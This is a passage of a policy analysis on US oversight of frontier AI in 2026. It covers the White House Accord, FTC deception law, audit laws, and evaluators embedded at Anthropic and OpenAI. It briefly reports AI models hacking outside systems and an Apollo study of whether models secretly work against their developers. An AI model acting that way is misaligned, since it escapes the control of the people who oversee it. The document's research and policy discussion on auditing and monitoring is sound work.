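On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The other members he named run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology work and the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

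The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, until around 1 February 2027. Its charter, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, covers how the government learns about breaches and hacks and how it could respond better under its existing authorities. A recommendation on incident reporting could be valuable because most of what the federal government knows about frontier developers depends on what they volunteer.

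Trump told the force both to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests, and its charter warns against overregulation. Days before his appointment as chairman, Clayton rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with AI's harms, as Asianet Newsable reports. He may be right, but the force's report is supposed to examine whether existing law is adequate, and he has already given an answer. He also has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), so the quality of the report will depend a lot on whom he asks for technical advice.

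Clayton defends the dual mandate by arguing that America has done this before. "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," he said in the same interview.

In 1926 Congress told the Commerce Department both to promote air travel and to license pilots and certify aircraft. Much of the industry wanted these rules because the public was afraid to fly. But unlike federal AI testing now, certification was never voluntary, and an airline couldn't decline it and still sell tickets.

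Congress also spent much of the following 70 years separating promotion from safety. After a 1935 airliner crash killed a senator, the Commerce Department blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department's navigation aids. In 1938 Congress took aviation safety away from the department, and in 1974 it made accident investigators fully independent because they might have to criticise the regulator. The change to the FAA's duties came in 1996. Separation wasn't sufficient, since the FAA later certified the Boeing 737 MAX. But aviation's history is still a poor argument for leaving promotion and safety together indefinitely.

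Airlines also have a stronger commercial reason to be safe than AI developers, whose models can harm people who aren't customers. A crash kills an airline's own passengers, and other passengers can switch to another airline, so promoting air travel requires a good safety record.

Clayton's other example is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, and it suits his argument better. It has to protect investors while helping companies raise money, and it has done both for decades. But it also has more than 4,000 employees, compulsory disclosure rules and the power to take companies to court, and the reported charter gives the Super Intelligence Force nothing comparable.

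## Voluntary safety commitments

A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that no statute requires a company to make. Some companies make these promises alone, as Anthropic did in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and some make them together at a government's request. A company that breaks one faces no automatic penalty, so it needs some other reason to keep a promise that has become expensive. There are four likely reasons:

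- Reputation: customers, staff and investors may abandon a company that breaks its word.
- Pressure from peers: rivals that made the same promise may complain, or stop keeping it themselves.
- The threat of legislation: companies may behave well to persuade legislators that they don't need to pass a law.
- Consumer-protection law: a false promise can be illegal deception even if the company didn't have to make it.

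All four are weak if nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept the promise.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The one-page text commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits", which the table summarises from passages quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

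| Layer | What each company promises | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack other systems | How good the controls must be, beyond "robust" |
| Internal team | Empower a team to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Whether the team can stop a release |
| Outside auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Who the auditor is, how often it reports and what it may see |
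| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that problems get fixed | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports |

The Accord has no penalties or deadlines. As Business Standard points out, it also doesn't create a common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that developers can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could hire an auditor for a week in 2029, keep the report private and still argue that it had complied.

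The internal team and the board committee could still be useful. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A safety team that reports to independent directors can take its warnings directly to them. This works only if the directors are willing to overrule management, which the Accord can't guarantee.

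Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology, in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

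There is little public evidence of what the signatories have done because of the Accord. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with new safeguards, and METR and Redwood published their review of its monitoring later that month, but work on both had begun before the Accord. None of the six companies appears to have publicly named an auditor appointed under the Accord or explained how it is meeting all four layers. They may be doing the work in private, and two months isn't long to set up an audit.

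### Was there a threat of legislation?

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a bill for mandatory safety reviews. He had introduced it with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

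The objection doesn't show how the Senate would have voted. Unanimous consent is a shortcut that senators often use for bills they expect to lose, because it forces an opponent to object in public. Two weeks earlier, a bill from Republican senator John Kennedy to require a "kill switch" in advanced AI models had failed the same way. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could cause more delay.

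Cruz was open to some legislation and had said he was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, on a bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Semafor described that bill as the only viable option before 2027. By the morning of 29 September, the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even be able to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

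The six companies therefore signed when a federal safety law looked unlikely soon, so the threat of one probably gave them little reason to go beyond a vague promise. The midterms increased that threat, because Democrats will control both houses from January. But Trump can still veto a bill, and state laws remain the more immediate prospect.

### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against some broken promises. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and could affect what they buy or do. The FTC has used this test for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

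If a signatory told hospitals that an independent auditor checks its safeguards but had never hired one, the FTC would have a strong case, because the claim is specific and false and could lead a hospital to choose the product. A claim to have "robust" controls would be much harder to disprove. If a company sincerely planned to hire an auditor and later changed its mind, the FTC would probably have to show that the company kept making the claim afterward. A company that openly withdraws its promise, as Anthropic did in February with its promise to pause, is in a safer position.

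The companies wrote in the Accord that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in their technology. This makes it harder for a signatory to argue that it made its promises to the president, not to consumers.

The FTC usually responds to a first deception with an order rather than a fine. The order, which often lasts 20 years, requires the company to stop the deception and may require regular outside assessments. A company that violates the order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC has found it harder to get customers' money back since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that it couldn't use its main method of recovering it.

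An FTC order could turn an AI developer's voluntary promise into a binding duty, as happened with Facebook's privacy promises. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking those promises, and the settlement that took effect in 2012 included no fine. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement. But AI changes a great deal in seven years, and the FTC can't use deception law to stop a dangerous model whose developer has described it honestly.

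On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so neither that disclosure nor the Accord can have prompted it. The FTC can demand internal documents, which could show whether companies kept their promises, but no charges over safety promises have been reported. The FTC's chairman also sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force, whose charter warns against overregulation, so the agency may be reluctant to bring a case unless the deception is blatant.

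### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The Accord resembles the eight commitments on AI that the Biden White House persuaded 15 companies to make in 2023. Apple joined them in July 2024. Four of the Accord's six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were in the first group to make the earlier commitments, Nvidia signed two months after them, and xAI never signed.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well the 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For each company and indicator, they searched for evidence published by the company itself by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 if the evidence was sufficient and 0 if it was insufficient or they found none.

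The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, equivalent to meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst with 13 percent, equivalent to 4. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, which partly explains its score.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, scored highest, each with at least 60 percent. Peer pressure might explain this, but the members were also among the largest developers, with the most staff to do safety work and write about it, so they might have scored just as well without the forum.

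Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 percent. The three indicators for this commitment were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which have now signed the Accord.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a low score is weak evidence that a company broke a promise. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their security secret, and only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. A high score could be too generous, because Wang and colleagues relied on companies' own descriptions and didn't inspect anything. The study also can't show that the commitments caused any of the good behaviour, since companies may already have been doing the same things.

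Some of the promises were too vague or too poorly targeted to test well. At first, the commitments covered only models more powerful than any on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release a new model that they didn't cover. The September 2023 version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. Some signatories also promised to protect model weights, although they mostly didn't develop models.

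Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what counts as keeping them, and that companies report publicly on what they have done, for example after six months. The Accord does neither. If its signatories followed the six-month suggestion, their first reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Economists have better evidence on voluntary safety commitments from an older industry, chemicals. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. The programme had no outside inspectors at first, and members faced no explicit penalty for ignoring the codes.

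Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Over the period from 1987 to 1996, they compared American chemical plants owned by members with plants owned by other companies. They weighted each plant's toxic emissions by how harmful the chemicals were, then compared the result with the amount expected for a plant of its size and type.

Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others to begin with, which suggests that some joined to improve their image. After the programme started, members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. Because companies chose whether to join, the study can't prove that Responsible Care made them worse, but it provides no evidence that promising to improve helped.

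The researchers could do this study only because a 1986 law required plants to report their toxic emissions. Wang and colleagues had no similar mandatory reports for AI, so they relied on what companies chose to publish. California's mandatory incident reports might eventually help fill this gap, if the state releases enough detail.

Later research on Responsible Care had more mixed results. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution from members' plants by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside it, but their companion study found that it substantially reduced accidents. One possible explanation is that an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. If this is right, AI companies will be better at keeping promises that protect their own systems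 and customers than promises that protect strangers.

Outside checks and penalties seem to help. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes. The only one that didn't attract mainly dirtier companies was a forestry programme whose association expelled members for breaking the rules. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires outside audits, cut their emissions more than the others. Facilities chose whether to seek certification, and although the researchers tried to adjust for this, it may still explain some of the difference. Responsible Care started requiring outside certification in the 2000s.

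The Accord calls for outside auditors from the beginning, which makes it better designed than Responsible Care was in 1988. But it doesn't provide for expelling a company that fails its audit, and the public might never find out about the failure. The value of the audits will also depend on how the companies choose and pay the auditors.

### Drafts for law, or substitutes for it

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to SB 53. Developers wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, which showed legislators that the frameworks were feasible, and California then made them compulsory for large developers. Companies that had already followed such frameworks for two years would find it harder to argue that the requirement was impossible. The 2023 commitments were also meant to be temporary, as companies said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

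Voluntary commitments can also outlast binding rules. Wang and colleagues note that the 2023 commitments remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's executive order in 2025. But no one was checking whether companies kept them, so they were a poor replacement for mandatory reports.

The Accord is less convincing as a draft for law, because Illinois passed its requirement for yearly outside audits two months before the signing. Large developers there must comply from January 2028. If the signatories start their audits promptly, the public could get some of the law's benefit up to 15 months early. Illinois also requires companies to report on their audits, so its law will be better than the Accord even if every signatory keeps its promise.

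The objection to voluntary commitments is that they give politicians an excuse not to legislate, and some politicians clearly want one. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that Johnson argued earlier in September that Congress needed more time and that AI companies bore responsibility for safety. It also quotes Sacks telling companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to regulate themselves. The Senate talks had stalled before anyone signed the Accord, so the Accord can't have caused that failure, but it could still make it easier for Congress to do nothing in 2027.

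Voluntary arrangements can be opaque on the government's side too. In an August letter, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration's standards for judging new models were unclear (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Without clear standards, Congress can't easily tell whether a voluntary system works well enough to make a law unnecessary.

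Voluntary safety commitments don't always prevent legislation, but they can limit it. After Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, California settled for SB 53, which imposes duties close to what AI companies had already volunteered to do. Such commitments therefore seem to make modest laws easier to pass, and may make strict ones look less necessary.

Some of the companies may not resist being held to their promises. In June, OpenAI urged Congress to build on state laws, including the one in Illinois, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. All six signatories of the Accord also agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The new Congress could put the same four layers in a bill, with deadlines, published audits and fines, and ask each company whether it would support it.

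## Checks delegated to companies and hired auditors

An outside safety check is worth little if the company can replace a checker it doesn't like. Suppose a law required developers to show that their models refuse to help with cyberattacks. A state could arrange the check in four ways:

- In self-certification, the developer runs the tests and declares that its model has passed. American carmakers do this for federal safety standards, and the government tests some of the cars afterwards.
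- In delegated certification, the developer's own employees decide whether the model passes, but they act on the regulator's behalf and with its authority.
- A hired auditor is an outside firm that the developer chooses and pays.
- An assigned auditor is an outside firm that the state chooses, even if the developer bears the cost.

A state can also license several auditors and let the developer pick one. Licensing keeps out unqualified firms, but the developer can still choose the most lenient licensed auditor.

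American oversight of frontier AI is mostly self-certification today. Better evidence on the alternatives comes from aircraft and from factories in India.

### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

The FAA has let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work for more than 70 years, largely because it can't afford to do it all itself. In 2019 its acting head, Dan Elwell, told senators that doing so would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

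For much of that time, the FAA chose individual engineers at a company and dealt with them directly. In 2009 it gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, which let the company pick the people who would act for the FAA and put them under Boeing managers. About 45 FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who worked under this authorization. The FAA divided the certification of the 737 MAX into 87 plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of them to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

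The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep turns at high speed. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

MCAS originally acted only when it detected both a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air and strong g-forces. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after finding similar handling problems at low speeds, Boeing removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now set MCAS off, and the software could act again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it.

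### What the FAA didn't know

The inspector general found that Boeing didn't send certification documents describing the March 2016 change to the FAA. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decide how much training pilots need said they didn't. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked those training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. A jury later acquitted him of fraud, but Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the training officials.

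Boeing also withheld the results of a 2012 simulator session. One of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. At least four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

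The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

The committee's report, which its Republican members did not endorse, blamed commercial pressure for many of Boeing's choices. Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient rival aircraft, so Boeing wanted to deliver the MAX quickly. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Describing MCAS to the FAA as a powerful new system would have made that requirement more likely. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

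Delegation explains only part of the FAA's failure in overseeing Boeing. The FAA had kept the decision about pilot training for itself and still got it wrong, because Boeing controlled the information the agency relied on. A government that certified frontier models with its own staff could make the same mistake if it relied on developers to tell it when a model had changed.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve the people who act for it, and managers may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems that can control an aircraft without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates certain work on critical new features, it must also check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

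These changes helped, but Boeing still paid the people doing the checks. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the act found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough order.

### Didn't flying get safer?

Defenders of delegation can point out that flying became much safer over decades in which regulators were delegating work to manufacturers. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) puts the worldwide risk of dying in an accident or attack at about one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77. The risk fell to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, even though that period includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

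This is good evidence that an industry can be very safe with delegated checks, but much weaker evidence that delegation made it safe. Engines, flight simulators and collision warnings improved over the same decades. Independent investigators also examined crashes, and regulators made airlines fix the problems the investigators found. Much of the improvement came while the FAA still chose the people who acted for it.

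Frontier AI has no compulsory certification to delegate and no permanent body to investigate accidents, and a serious failure inside a developer may never become public. Copying the delegation model would be risky without the institutions that catch its mistakes.

### The Gujarat experiment

An outside auditor has no boss at the company it audits, but the company is still its client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In Gujarat, India, factories with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's regulator.

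The economists worked with the regulator on a trial covering 473 plants. They left the old system in place for about half of them, chosen at random, and made four changes for the rest:

- The auditor was one that the experiment had assigned at random.
- The money came from a central pool, at a fixed fee.
- Engineers from independent technical colleges repeated some of the measurements soon after the audit.
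- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but re-checks showed that 59 percent did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which is consistent with auditors falsifying them to protect clients.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, which makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest firms. The plants also cut their pollution by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

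The trial introduced most of the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It also depended on a regulator that could close a plant for serious violations. Honest reports would probably have had less effect if nobody had been able to act on them.

AI audits would be harder to re-check than measurements of a chimney's emissions, which two engineers can expect to be similar. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. A second auditor could fairly easily repeat the work on narrower questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described.

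### The American audit rules compared

The table compares three sets of rules and one bill still before Congress. The Illinois column follows the text of SB 315. The California column combines SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), with AB 1405, a companion law that sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. The last column describes the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July.

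| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | Company | Developer | Developer, if it wants one | Developer |
| Who pays | Not specified | Developer; payment can't depend on the result | Client, at market rates; payment can't depend on the result | Developer |
| Who licenses the auditor | Nobody | Nobody, but the auditor must show competence | State designates verifiers and registers auditors | Commerce Department licenses verifiers |
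| What the auditor may see | Not specified | Unredacted material reasonably needed for the audit | Left to the contract | Unredacted material, for verifiers |
| Who reads the report | A board committee | Developer; the state and public get a redacted version | Client; the state gets reports on verifiers' methods | Commerce oversees the verifiers |
| What follows a failure | Company promises to fix problems | Fines for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, up to $1 million, then $3 million | A verifier can lose its designation | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

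All four fail the first two items on the Gujarat checklist, because the company still picks the auditor and none of them sets up a central pool. Illinois bans payments that depend on an audit's findings, but a developer can still punish a critical auditor by hiring a different one the next year.

Illinois could fix this by building on its law, which already charges large developers a fee, divided among them, to cover the state's costs. The legislature could add the cost of audits to that fee and let the state assign auditors from an approved list. Developers would have fair concerns about trade secrets and the auditors' competence, especially while few firms can do this work, but the state could let them object to a particular auditor for a stated reason.

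None of the four clearly provides for systematic re-checks either. Officials could remove a bad auditor under the licences in California and in the federal bill, but only after someone discovered that the auditor was bad.

Illinois's SB 315 gives auditors broad access, but a developer can make them work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes developers as giving the audit report to the state, but the act requires them to send only a redacted copy. Redactions must protect something specific, such as trade secrets or public safety, and the developer has to explain them, but they could still hide the most worrying passages from officials.

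According to The X Radio, concerns from Anthropic and other organisations led to amendments that clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of company secrets. Developers have useful knowledge of all three, but they will also be audited.

California's approach is the weakest for now. A state agency must write rules by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but SB 813 expressly doesn't require anyone to hire one. A developer might hire one to help defend a lawsuit, because the law makes an audit under the state's standards relevant evidence in cases about harm from AI. That could encourage good audits, or it could lead companies to look for an auditor who will produce helpful evidence. Ramos reported for local television that the governor's office called the two laws the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, although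 Illinois had enacted compulsory audits two months earlier.

The federal bill would require the most ambitious audits. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), each "very large" developer would have to retain a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether its framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. PolicyRisk gives the thresholds as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains that a separate auditor would certify that a large developer follows its framework.

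Like the Illinois auditor, the Accord's auditor could pass a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework, but the verifier should object that the framework is too weak. The Accord doesn't clearly call for judging the framework's strength, because the text quoted by The Western Journal has the auditor check whether a company's controls "are operating as intended".

### How sure can an auditor be?

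Two honest audits can deserve very different amounts of trust, because one auditor might read documents that the company selected while another questions staff and inspects the systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of the results can see this difference.

Level 1 auditing matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. Level 2 gives auditors more private information, relies less on the company's statements and covers the whole organisation as well as its models. The paper calls for the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

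A careful reviewer who trusted Boeing's documents could still have missed the change to MCAS on the 737 MAX. With access to internal test records and private interviews, the reviewer would have had a better chance of finding it.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. A developer can change a model or its safeguards within days, so a yearly audit like the one Illinois requires could be out of date for most of the year. They suggest combining periodic reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after major releases or incidents.

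To keep auditors honest, they recommend public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. They would also create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress set up in 2002 to inspect the accountants of public companies. This body could do the kind of re-checks that helped in Gujarat.

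Many of the proposal's contributors belong to organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work well, but their organisations could gain funding and influence if auditing became compulsory. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be, not how safe a company is, so a level 2 audit could conclude quite reliably that a developer's safeguards were poor.

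### Licensing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes a more radical approach, in which governments set the outcomes they want and license private firms as regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete for customers. The paper works through the example of commercial drones whose AI an attacker might fool.

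In that example, a government could set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might require certain tests before a drone flies, and another might monitor drones in the air. If both kept accidents below the limit, drone companies would choose the cheaper or more convenient one, and regulators would have a reason to invent better methods. The government would revoke the licence of a regulator that missed the target. Under self-regulation, by contrast, the companies themselves decide what counts as safe enough.

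Regulators could compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies earned fees from the banks whose products they rated, and gave high ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed. Clark and Hadfield cite this case and the 737 MAX as warnings. They find more encouraging lessons in private certification of medical devices and in British legal services, and argue that governments can design the market to limit collusion.

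Delegating oversight to private regulators works best when the government can measure the outcome. With drones, for example, officials can count accidents to see which regulator is failing. Counting catastrophes wouldn't work for frontier AI, because the acceptable number is zero and even a lenient regulator could go years without one. The government would have to judge the regulators by the quality of their work, which requires much of the expertise that they were supposed to provide.

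The FRONTIER Act includes part of this idea. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed it as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. If Congress pursues this, it would be safer for the Commerce Department to assign the verifier, so that verifiers compete for a licence and a good record rather than for a developer's approval.

### Evaluators inside the companies

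In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have started, though Anthropic has gone further.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The six can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

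Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and only METR is at the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

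Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could still do good work, but it has more to lose from a harsh report than a nonprofit that funds its own work. It isn't clear that Illinois law would disqualify such a firm, because the act bars auditors with a "financial interest" in the developer but doesn't define the term.

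Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But bank examiners are public officials who can demand information and support enforcement, while Anthropic can end METR's access. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six people can still investigate a few questions well, but if they report nothing on other questions, that does not mean they approve.

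OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and presents them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than METR had proposed.
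- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation requirement could discourage inaccurate claims, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from the people most likely to know about a problem.

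Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. Evaluators don't have employee-level access, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of the projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach and knew how such access worked in practice, though they may resent the company.

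OpenAI calls this a first phase. It plans a longer assessment in early 2027, in which Transluce would have access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. Apollo's reports probably won't appear before spring 2027. If they embarrass OpenAI and it renews the arrangement anyway, that would be better evidence of independence than anything in the current contracts.

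## Government pressure on developers to drop safeguards

Outside evaluators can report that a developer's safeguards are weak, but they can't protect a safeguard that the government wants removed. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, and blacklisted the company when it refused. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether the blacklisting was legal.

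### Four things a government can do

A government that dislikes a company's safeguards has at least four options:

- It can regulate, by setting a rule for every company of a certain kind.
- It can decline to buy from the company, as any customer can.
- An official can threaten the company informally, warning of some harm unless it changes its behaviour.
- It can punish the company for the limits it sets or for what it says.

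American law gives the government a lot of freedom as a buyer, but less when it acts because of someone's speech. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled for a rubbish collector named Umbehr, who said that a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials. The First Amendment protects contractors from that kind of retaliation, though judges must also weigh the government's interests as a customer. Much of the Anthropic case therefore depends on whether officials acted because the company refused a contract term or because it criticised the government.

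### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

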